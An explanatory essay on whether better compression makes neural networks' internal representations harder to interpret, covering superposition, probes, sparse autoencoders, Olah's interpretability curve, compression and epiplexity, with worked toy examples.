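# Does better compression make a neural network's representations harder to read?

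## The argument, the reply and the terms they need

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting its data, such as the next word of a text or the label of a photograph. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network learns, and the finished weights come with no explanation of what they do. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs.

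Researchers disagree about whether neural networks will become harder to read as they improve. Some argue that a better predictor compresses its data better and packs what it has learned more tightly, so networks' internal representations must become steadily harder for people to read as the networks become more capable. Others expect the representations to become easier to read, at least for a while, because the shortest description of a world full of trees, prices and grammatical rules may well use the concepts of a tree, a price and a grammatical rule.

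### Representations, features and two tools for reading them

A network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the layer's representation of the input. The length of the list is the layer's width, *m*.

An artificially small layer with *m* = 3 might represent the French word "fromage" as (2, 1, 0). Suppose training has assigned the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to "this word is French", (0.8, −0.6, 0) to "this word names a food" and (0, 0, 1) to "this word is inside quotation marks". We measure how strongly a property is present by multiplying each entry of the representation by the matching entry of the property's direction and adding the products. French comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, food to 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and quotation marks to 0. Each of these properties is a feature, which means something about the input that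 the network represents. Researchers look for directions as well as at single entries because an entry can be puzzling on its own, as the first one is here, since it responds to both French words and foods.

Treating features as directions is an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, calls it useful in some settings and lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

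A layer stores *d* features, of which *k* are active on one input. The toy layer has *d* = 3, and "fromage" has *k* = 2. A large language model may need features for legal Latin, chess notation and the names of rivers, almost none of which matter when the text is about cheese, so *k* is much smaller than *d*. This condition is called sparsity. A fourth feature in the toy layer would have no perpendicular direction left, so it would have to overlap with the others, which is called superposition. Reading one feature would then pick up some error, called interference, from any overlapping features that were active. Sparsity matters because it means few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because single activations can have several unrelated meanings without it.

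Researchers in this area often use two tools to read representations. The first is a probe, a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a known property from a layer's activations. A probe trained on the toy layer with enough words labelled French or not French should learn a direction close to (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a probe predicts the property well, the layer contains information about that property, but the network may not use it.

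A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. A person or another model then inspects the texts that activate a direction and proposes a name for it. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these directions may play no causal role in the original network.

### The argument in four premises

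1. *Better prediction is better compression.* A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 allows someone to write that word down in one bit. A probability of 1/8 costs three bits. The code length of a text falls as the predictions improve.
2. *Better compression means denser internal codes.* To predict more, a network must store more features in a limited width, so the packing ratio *d*/*m* (all stored features, per dimension) goes up.
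3. *Denser codes are harder to decode.* More features share each dimension, interference grows, and a probe or a sparse autoencoder has more trouble separating one feature from another.
4. *A tightly compressed model has no short faithful explanation.* Once the redundancy is gone, a complete account of the model has to be about as long as the model.

The first premise is mathematics, and few people dispute it. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what training actually produces, and both appear in the current research literature. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey that covers the scaling of interpretability methods, lists as one obstacle the hypothesis that superposition is more severe in larger models. Under this hypothesis, the number of superposed features may grow with capacity, which would make sparse autoencoders harder to train and features harder to isolate. But growth in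 the number of features would not by itself establish premise 2, because larger models are usually wider too. If *d* and *m* both double, the layer stores more features at the same packing ratio.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) state the fourth premise most plainly, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The weights are at least a billion times larger, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that any explanation could compress a model that much. If one did, they add, it might suggest that the model could have been far smaller in the first place. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, programmers would have solved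 the problem long ago. They argue that a summary of only the core features loses the rare cases for which no simple rule works, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

This is a good argument against a paragraph-length explanation, but a weaker one against a faithful account the length of an encyclopaedia. Premise 4 is also about models with no slack, which fits awkwardly with the same essay's observation that models often have enough slack to keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

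Without premise 2, premise 3 could be true and still have no bearing on capable networks. Premise 4 depends on neither, because it concerns the length of a description of the whole model, not the crowding inside one layer.

### The reply in three steps

The reply accepts premise 1 and draws a different conclusion from it.

- (a) *Compressing a structured world finds reusable abstractions.* An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what helps to predict many other things and drops the rest.
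- (b) *Different learners find the same ones.*
- (c) *People recognise them.*

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed something close to this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he splits it into three claims. Abstractability holds that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system captures whatever is relevant "far away" from it. In one of his examples, a few of the many quantities one could measure about a sled and a hill are enough to predict the sled's speed. Convergence holds that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility holds that these summaries are the abstractions people already use in everyday thought and language. He considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims and convergence a mathematical one.

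Abstractability is a claim about the world. Step (a) is slightly stronger, because it also assumes that a learner under pressure to predict will find the summaries that are available. Step (b) also doesn't imply (c), since many networks could agree on a set of concepts that no person has ever used.

The reply also applies to only part of what a predictor has to store. Telephone numbers and the spellings of surnames follow few general rules, and a network that predicts text well will store many such facts alongside its abstractions.

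### Three senses of "readable"

The argument and the reply are partly about different things, because "readable" has at least three senses. A representation is *decodable* if some practical procedure can recover the feature values from it. It is *briefly explainable* if there is a faithful account of it short enough for a person to use. It is *recognisable* if the recovered features match concepts that people have or can learn. The toy layer above is readable in all three senses.

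A large network can be recognisable without being briefly explainable. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, in 2019, imagined a kind of reverse compiler that turns a network into code. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019), describes Olah's thinking at length, and Olah confirmed in a comment that the description was accurate. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel and still be faithful to the network and understandable by people. Each function would make sense, but nobody could keep the whole program in mind.

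When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the same team gave a working definition. The readable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on final accuracy. This definition excludes the loose approximations that are often accepted as explanations.

The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero may have features that are decodable but not yet recognisable. Olah, who stressed that he was speculating, thought that it must have abstractions that human Go players neither have nor anticipate. A sparse autoencoder might isolate one of these cleanly, and an experimenter might even change the program's moves by adjusting it, although no player could say what it was. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description.

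Daniel Filan described the reverse case in a later review posted under evhub's summary. Humans easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A network could likewise be full of familiar concepts that no available tool can extract.

Premises 2 and 3 are reasons to doubt decodability, premise 4 is a reason to doubt brief explanation, and step (c) of the reply is a reason to expect recognisability. All four claims could be true of the same network. People would know its concepts but find them hard to decode, and a full account of the network would run to millions of lines.

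### Olah's curve

Much of the dispute goes back to a graph that Olah drew for a talk in about 2017 and that Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* brought to a wider audience. It plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong the model is. As the post describes it, the line starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a very simple model such as a linear regression. It then drops into what became known as the "valley of confused abstractions", where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on rough, muddled substitutes. The line rises again for stronger models, whose concepts are crisper. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the line to fall again somewhere around human-level performance, as models move to concepts that are still crisp but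 increasingly alien.

Olah described the abstractions in the last stretch as extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, though doing so takes "more and more effort". Hubinger suspected that the final decline appears only because the reader is assumed to be an unaided human, and that a human with AI assistance might keep up.

Filan found the evidence for the climb weak. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about this with confidence without knowing how a network constructs a "concept". He also noted that searching for the image that most activates a given neuron produces bizarre, unrecognizable pictures if the search has few enough constraints.

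Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, questioned whether the valley exists, at least for language. He observed that one-layer transformers (the smallest version of the architecture behind modern language models) are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to read. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, the post that records the exchange, suggests how the curve could still hold. One-layer transformers may sit at its far left, before the valley, where models are easy to interpret, and today's large models may not have crossed the valley yet. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, might be too small to register that "cheese" and "fromage" name the same thing, while a larger model might get it. The post then asks whether a still more powerful model would make that shared concept hard to extract again.

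Nanda's observation alone does not settle the matter, since the curve also has easy models at its left end. The absence of any recovery further along would count against the curve. But the curve is hard to test if the recovery can always lie beyond current models, and this defence of the curve relies on that possibility. One commenter proposed changing the vertical axis to the total amount of a model's ability that people can interpret. A tiny transformer scores low on that measure because it has little to understand, and the total could rise with scale even while the share that people understand falls.

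Olah then joined the discussion and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. It had always been a vague intuition, he said. The pattern behind it came from vision models. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, large convolutional models may be slightly easier, and AlexNet and then InceptionV1 are noticeably better. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic, and offered several explanations for them:

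- Weak models cannot express the right abstractions and fall back on a mixture of bad heuristics, more complicated than the truth. This was the original idea.
- Weak models overfit, which is to say that they memorise peculiarities of their training data, and overfitting makes features less interpretable. AlexNet and InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, a harder dataset that leaves less room for it.
- The stronger models have less superposition. In some cases a model with more neurons stores fewer features that way.
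- Overfitting causes superposition. A memorised feature responds to very specific inputs, so it is rarely active, and rarely active features are the cheapest ones to overlap.
- The pattern is peculiar to vision, or to the few models that he had studied.

He suspected a mixture, but the explanations lead to different forecasts. If confused heuristics are the cause, more capability should make representations easier to read until the concepts turn alien. If overfitting is the cause, harder or more plentiful data should help, and size should matter only indirectly. How designers train a network may also matter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that interpretability measures improved with computing power in models with a built-in concept module.

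Olah thought superposition was "really the driving force" in language models, because their features seem to be much sparser than those of vision models. The argument for language models therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Expectations about that premise conflict. In some of Olah's cases larger models store fewer features in superposition, while *Not All Attention Is Equal* hypothesizes that superposition gets worse with size.

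## What better prediction implies about a network's internals

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, encoding that token takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.32 bits when *p* is 0.8, and 6.64 bits when *p* is 0.01. Probabilities multiply along a text, so their logarithms add, and the code length of the whole text is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens.

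Training also minimises this sum, since the log-loss, the usual measure of a language model's error, is the same quantity averaged over tokens. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that standard language model training therefore already optimises for maximum compression.

### From a predictor to a compressor

Giving every token a separate code would lose the saving, because a code can't be 0.32 bits long. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the entire text as one number between 0 and 1.

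Delétang and colleagues illustrate arithmetic coding with the string "AIXI". Their example model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder narrows the interval from [0, 1) to [0, 0.45). After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the coder keeps that share of the interval, which leaves [0.09, 0.36). The remaining two letters narrow it further. The coder then writes a binary fraction that falls inside the final interval, here the seven bits 0101010. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave each letter, so good predictions leave a wide interval, which a short number can identify.

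To recover the text, a decoder runs the same model. It finds the letter whose interval contains the number, feeds that letter to the model, and repeats with the new probabilities. The compressed text is only a few bits longer in total than the ideal code length. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version ℓ bits longer, one can treat 2^−ℓ as the probability of that letter. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to generate the missing halves of photographs. The results were poor, and noisier than those of a language model.

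They also measured how much real models compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Chinchilla is a family of language models from DeepMind, and LZMA2 is a compressor similar to gzip but stronger. They trained the 3.2-million-weight network themselves on the first tenth of the same text.

| Compressor | Compressed size, % of original | The same, with the model's weights included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
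| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | 10.2 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The largest Chinchilla model, trained mainly on text, also compressed images and speech better than the formats designed for them. It reduced images to 43.4% of their original size according to the paper's abstract, or 48.0% according to its results table, compared with 58.5% for PNG. It reduced speech to 16.4% according to the abstract, or 21.0% according to the table, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Random data grew slightly, to 100.8% of its original size.

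More recent, much smaller models have continued the trend. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion weights to compress Simple English Wikipedia to 0.88 bits per byte. The best conventional program in their comparison, xz, reached 2.41. A model with 7 billion weights reached 0.65, though on a single file. The smaller model averaged 3.46 bits per token, which corresponds to a probability of about one in eleven. Source code was more predictable, at 2.20 bits per token, or a probability of a little over one in five.

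Premise 1 therefore holds in theory and in practice. But code length depends only on a model's outputs, so it doesn't by itself establish premise 2, which is about the model's layers.

### Three things called compression

The last column of the table shows that the word "compression" is ambiguous. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion weights made the compressed text shorter but the model 70 times larger. The survey *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) describes a disagreement over whether the compressed size should include the weights. Delétang and colleagues report the total both ways. Yan and colleagues leave the weights out, arguing that one model can be used for any number of files.

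Premise 1 is about shortening the data, but premise 4 depends on shortening the description of the model. A measure covers both only if it adds the size of the weights to the length of the compressed data, which ordinary log-loss does not do. When Delétang and colleagues included the weights, they found a best model size for each amount of data, beyond which a larger network increased the total length.

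Premise 2 needs a third kind of compression, squeezing more features into fewer dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure it directly. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each recovered feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation. They then compute the entropy of these shares, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and take e^*H* as the effective number of features. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activation, the count falls towards one. Dividing this number by the number of neurons gives a version of the packing ratio that counts only features the autoencoder recovers, weighted by use. A ratio of 2 means the layer has twice as many effective features as neurons.

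One of their measurements bears on the step from premise 1 to premise 2. They followed a network through "grokking", an abrupt change in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to solve new ones. As the network's predictions on unseen data improved, its ratio of effective features to neurons dropped sharply. Its width stayed the same, so its features had become less crowded. They also found that networks trained on algorithmic tasks stayed at or below one effective feature per neuron even under compression, probably because the inputs were not sparse. These results show that prediction can improve without denser packing, but the networks were small and trained on artificial problems, and a large language model may behave differently.

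### Separating the regularities from the noise

Perhaps a better predictor must contain more information, even if it does not have to pack that information more tightly. Checking this requires dividing a code length into what the model has learned and what it still cannot predict.

A *two-part code* does this by writing down a model first and then the data with the model's help. Its length is

*L*(*H*) + log₂(1/*P*(*x* | *H*)),

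where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits that describe the model *H* and the second term is the code length of the data *x* under that model. Take a record of 1,000 coin tosses with 800 heads. Written out toss by toss, it takes 1,000 bits. The statement "there were 800 heads" takes about 10 bits, and picking out the right sequence among all those with 800 heads takes about 717 more, for a total of 727. The 10 bits describe a regularity of the coin. The 717 bits are noise.

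In the 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a curve, now known as the Kolmogorov structure function, that makes this division for any data. Its value at α is the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains the data and that a program of at most α bits can describe. This is the number of bits still needed to single out the data within that set. In the coin example the curve starts at 1,000 and falls to about 717 when α is about 10. Unless the tosses have some further pattern, the model has then captured all the regularities and can only memorise individual tosses. The curve bends at this point, and each further bit of model saves only one bit of data.

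The structure function allows unlimited computing time, which makes it a poor guide to what a network can learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of two fluids mixing. The swirls look complicated, but a short program could reproduce them given enough computation, so by Kolmogorov's standard they contain little structure. The paper proposes a measure called *epiplexity*, which is roughly the structure that an observer with limited time can extract from data. It is defined using the program that minimises its own length plus the expected code length of the data, among all programs that finish within a time limit *T*. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected code length is the data's time-bounded entropy.

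Finzi and colleagues use training runs to estimate how much structure a network has learned. Their simpler method adds up the gap between the loss at each step and the final loss, so a long, large fall in the loss counts as a lot of learned structure. A more rigorous method, which trains a second network on samples from the first, generally gives smaller estimates but ranks datasets similarly.

They tried this on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15 the pattern repeats, and the models learned it quickly, so both quantities were small. Rule 30 is just as short, but its output was effectively random to the models, and they extracted almost no structure from it. Under rule 54 the models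 kept improving during training, and the epiplexity was high.

Finzi and colleagues argue that epiplexity normally grows with computing power while the unpredictable remainder shrinks. If so, a better predictor normally has to contain more, which supports half of premise 2. Two of their experiments complicate this.

In the first, models with little computing power learned more and more moving patterns and collisions to predict rule 54. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell. The model had probably found the short rule that generates every row. Finzi and colleagues think that such shortcuts are uncommon in natural data, and that more computation there usually reveals more structure.

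The second experiment used chess games. One set of models was trained on the moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. Models trained on it had a longer code but higher epiplexity, and after further training they were better at judging which side was ahead. Both sets did about equally well on chess puzzles. The models that compressed the games less well had therefore learned more structure from them.

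Epiplexity counts the bits in a program, so even where it rises, the increase doesn't show whether the extra structure went into more layers, wider layers or tighter packing within the same layers.

### The random-looking message

Much of the intuition that better compression makes representations unreadable comes from a different fact, that an optimally compressed file looks like a series of coin tosses. If someone could predict its next bit from the earlier bits with better than even odds, a second compressor could use the pattern to make the file shorter. *The Physical Limits of Communication* (Michael Lachmann, M. E. J. Newman and Cristopher Moore, 2004) extends the point to radio signals, showing that a receiver who doesn't know the format can't distinguish the most efficient transmission from the glow of a warm object. If training drives networks towards optimal compression, their activations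 might end up looking like noise too.

Data can have a simple explanation that no practical reader will find. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum possible entropy for any observer with a realistic time limit, even though a short program produced it. There is also some evidence that networks look random to simple methods of analysis. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a 38-million-weight network with gzip and LZMA2, the file shrank only to 92.2% and 89.1% of its original size, respectively. These programs mainly detect repeated strings, though, and the weights could easily contain other kinds of regularity.

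The optimally compressed object is the file that the arithmetic coder produces, so the argument is wrong to treat the network's activations as the compressed message. The coder is a separate program that runs on the network's output probabilities, and the activations never go into the file. Log-loss measures only the bits in the file, so training to reduce it doesn't directly push the network to remove redundancy from its activations.

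A network's activations also seem to tolerate small errors that would corrupt a compressed file with no redundancy. Yan and colleagues faced this problem when they sped up compression by letting the encoder process whole blocks of tokens at once, while the decoder still processed one token at a time. Computers round their sums, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles them in a different batch. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, because 2049 rounds down to 2048. Such rounding changes the network's scores only slightly and would hardly matter to somebody generating text, but if the encoder and decoder disagree about a single token, every later token is corrupted.

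A network also has to use its own representations. A zip file can be arbitrarily scrambled because a separate program unpacks it before anyone needs the contents, but a layer's activations go straight to the next layer. A typical neuron there multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple cut-off. Suppose a layer stored "this word is French" by switching on exactly one of two entries, and "not French" by switching on both or neither. No single neuron of that kind could detect the feature, because if its weights were large enough for either entry to pass the cut-off alone, both together would pass it too. The network could recover the feature with extra neurons and another layer, but it would be using capacity to undo its own scrambling. A pattern across twenty entries would take even more capacity to undo, and later layers would have to decrypt an encrypted version.

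This is a good reason to expect that simple operations can recover features, at least those that the next layer uses. It is a weaker reason for features that the network needs only much later, because several layers together can carry out a complicated computation. Researchers also have an advantage over the receiver in Lachmann, Newman and Moore's argument, because they have the later layers and can study what those layers respond to. But those layers turn activations into predictions without providing labels for the features. The reply is about whether features can be decoded, and it leaves open whether anyone would recognise them.

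### Two layers with the same code length

A small example shows a more basic problem with premise 2. Suppose a network needs four features, one each for French, German, Latin and Welsh words, and each word belongs to at most one of these languages. A wide version has one neuron for each language, so its layer has four dimensions and a packing ratio (total stored features per dimension) of 1.

A narrow version has only two dimensions. It assigns French the direction (1, 0), German (0, 1), Latin (−1, 0) and Welsh (0, −1). In the next layer, one neuron per language multiplies the representation by that language's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. A strongly French word might have the representation (2, 0). The French neuron then outputs 2, the Latin neuron computes −2 and outputs 0, and the other two output 0. The wide network would pass on the same values.

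If everything after this point is the same, the two networks give every token the same probability, so every text has exactly the same code length under both. Yet the narrow layer has a packing ratio of 2 and neither of its entries has a single meaning, while the wide layer can be read neuron by neuron. A fall in code length therefore can't by itself imply that a layer has become denser.

Premise 2 requires a limit on width. If a network has more useful features than dimensions, and its designers won't add dimensions, it can improve its predictions by letting features share dimensions. A limit is a reasonable assumption because larger networks take more computation to run. *Information Capacity* (2025), which rates language models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use, describes the same trade-off, in which larger models predict better but use more computation.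 But larger models are usually wider too, so for premise 2 to hold as models grow, the number of features worth storing would have to grow faster than the width.

### Compact codes and sparse codes

An efficient code need not be crowded, even under a tight budget. The vision scientist David Field distinguished compact codes from sparse ones in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994). A *compact* code represents its inputs with as few units as possible. A *sparse* code may keep all its units, or even add some, but uses only a few for any one input.

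Eight on/off units are enough to encode 256 species of bird, since 2⁸ = 256. In this compact code, each unit is on for half of the species, so a reader learns almost nothing about birds from knowing that unit 3 is on. On average, four units are on at a time. A sparse code could use 256 units, one for each species, with only one on at a time. Both codes identify the species and carry the same 8 bits when all species are equally common. The compact code needs fewer units, but the sparse code has fewer on at a time, which matters in a brain because firing uses energy.

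Field argued that compact coding could not explain the cells of the mammalian visual system. He ran 55 photographs of natural scenes through filters that respond much as those cells do, and measured how sparse the responses were. Sparse responses are near zero most of the time and occasionally large. They were sparsest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex. The filters had moved the redundancy in the scenes into the pattern of activity without reducing the number of units.

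Language models show a hint of something similar. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-7B's encodings became both more efficient and sparser across 57 stages of its training. The paper's measure of efficiency concerns how tightly the model groups words into categories, which is different from both code length and packing.

Superposition combines Field's two strategies. The features are sparse, as in his account of vision, but the layer stores them in fewer dimensions than there are features, as in a compact code. In the four-language layer, the features could share dimensions without error because two languages never occurred together. If a word could be both French and Latin, the two directions would cancel and the layer would lose both features.

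## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Real features sometimes occur together, unlike the four languages in the two-dimensional layer. When they do, a layer that overlaps them makes errors, but it can keep its features apart only by leaving some out. Whether the layer overlaps features or leaves some out depends on which increases the loss more.

### Two features in one dimension

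Suppose the layer has one dimension and only two features to store, French and Latin. Let *f*₁ be 1 for a French word and 0 for any other, and let *f*₂ do the same for Latin. Each is 1 with probability *p*, independently of the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out a case of this form. The layer stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, so a word that is only French gives 1, a word that is only Latin gives −1, and a Welsh word gives 0. The word "villa", which is both French and Latin, also gives 0.

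The next layer computes French as ReLU(*h*) and Latin as ReLU(−*h*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both outputs are correct unless the word belongs to both languages, which happens with probability *p*². In that case both outputs are 0 when they should be 1, so the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 2*p*². If the layer instead stores only French and the output for Latin is always 0, the output is wrong whenever the word is Latin, and the average squared error is *p*. Storing both features therefore gives a smaller error when 2*p*² < *p*, or when *p* is below 1/2.

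| *p* | Cost of dropping Latin | Cost of packing both | *R*², ReLU readout | *R*², best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

*R*² is the share of a feature's variation that a readout recovers. It is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. With the ReLU, *R*² equals 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which approaches 1 as the features become rare.

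The best linear readout of French is *p* + *h*/2. It gives about 1/2 for a French word, where the correct value is 1, and about −1/2 for a Latin word, where the correct value is 0. These errors occur whenever either feature is active, so *R*² stays at 1/2 even when the features are rarer. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear probe doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is absent. The limit applies to readouts that must estimate the feature's value as a linear function of *h*. A logistic regression also applies a cut-off, so it could separate *h* = 1 from 0 and −1.

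The crossover at 1/2 comes from comparing packing with a rather weak baseline, a network that drops Latin and outputs 0 for every word. If that network output the average, *p*, instead, its loss would fall to *p*(1 − *p*), and packing with the same ReLU readout would have the lower loss only when *p* is below 1/3. The difference hardly matters for rare features.

### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether training alone produces such arrangements. They built artificial data in which they knew every feature in advance. Each input is a list *f* of *d* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network must compress the list into a layer of *m* dimensions and then reconstruct it.

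The squeezing step is *h* = *Wf*. *W* is a grid of numbers with one column for each feature, and column *w*ᵢ is that feature's direction. The representation *h* is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read feature *i* back, the network measures *h* along *w*ᵢ, as in the "fromage" example, then adds an adjustable number *b*ᵢ, called a bias, and applies the ReLU. For all the features at once, the output is

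*f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wf* + *b*).

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the average of Σ *I*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance the experimenters assigned to feature *i*.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the *m* most important features, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, sparsity changes the result. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features of varying importance in two dimensions:

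- When the features are dense, training gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, four features share the two dimensions as two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions like French and Latin. The least important feature still has no place.
- At 90% sparsity, all five features fit, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

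One can see why by sorting the inputs by how many features are active. With five features, two or more are active together on about 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but on only 8% at 90%. The sparser the data, the more the loss depends on inputs with a single active feature. For inputs where that feature has the value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²,

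where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second is the interference that an active feature *i* causes in the reading of some other feature *j*. In a network without the ReLU, the second sum would contain the square of every overlap *w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ, and packing would never pay. The ReLU makes negative overlaps free, and a small negative bias cancels small positive ones. Opposite pairs are the first arrangement to appear because their overlap is −1, which costs nothing until both features are active.

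Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while directions two corners apart overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the other two read zero. A negative bias removes these false readings but also lowers the true one, and slightly longer directions in the trained networks compensate for this.

Readings are less accurate when two features are active. In an example from *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), features 1 and 2 are neighbours. Ignoring the bias, if both are active, feature 1 reads 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable. Features 1 and 3 are a worse combination because each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. Anyone relying on these readings would pick feature 2 over the two active features.

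A layer can map different combinations of features to the same point, and then no decoder can tell them apart. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) represent red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120° apart. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three primaries can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one colour, but this rules out salmon and white.

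Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, this share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1, a member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon has 2/5. The shares in a layer can't add up to more than *m*, and the five shares in a pentagon add up to exactly 2, the number of dimensions it occupies. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity levels, because training kept producing opposite pairs.

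Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition is noisily simulating a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, a crowded layer has a readable counterpart, and the difficulty is finding it. They also write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy network. The toy network has to reproduce every feature it receives, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token and can discard the rest. The features of the toy data are also independent and known in advance, unlike those of language.

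### How much the directions must overlap

A pentagon is a special shape in a very small space. For a layer of realistic width, the Welch bound gives a general limit. If *d* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, and *d* is larger than *m*, then at least one pair must overlap, positively or negatively, by at least

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which the 120° arrangement achieves. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.022 for 2,000 features, 0.030 for 10,000 and 0.032 for a million. With more than a handful of dimensions, it never exceeds 1/√*m* for any number of features, so it depends far more on the layer's width than on the number of features.

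A layer also has room for many directions that nearly reach this limit. Levine notes that if directions may overlap by a fixed small amount, the number that fit grows exponentially with the layer's width, *m*. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, and positive and negative overlaps are equally common.

This gives a rule of thumb for interference. Suppose a linear readout measures one feature while *k* others are active with a value of 1. Each of the others adds a positive or negative error of about 1/√*m*. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and their squares add up to about *k*/*m*, so the typical total error is about √(*k*/*m*). With 50 other active features, this is 0.22 in a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 0.07 in one with 10,000. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) analyzes the toy model with a slightly more exact version, which replaces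 1/*m* with the squared Welch bound.

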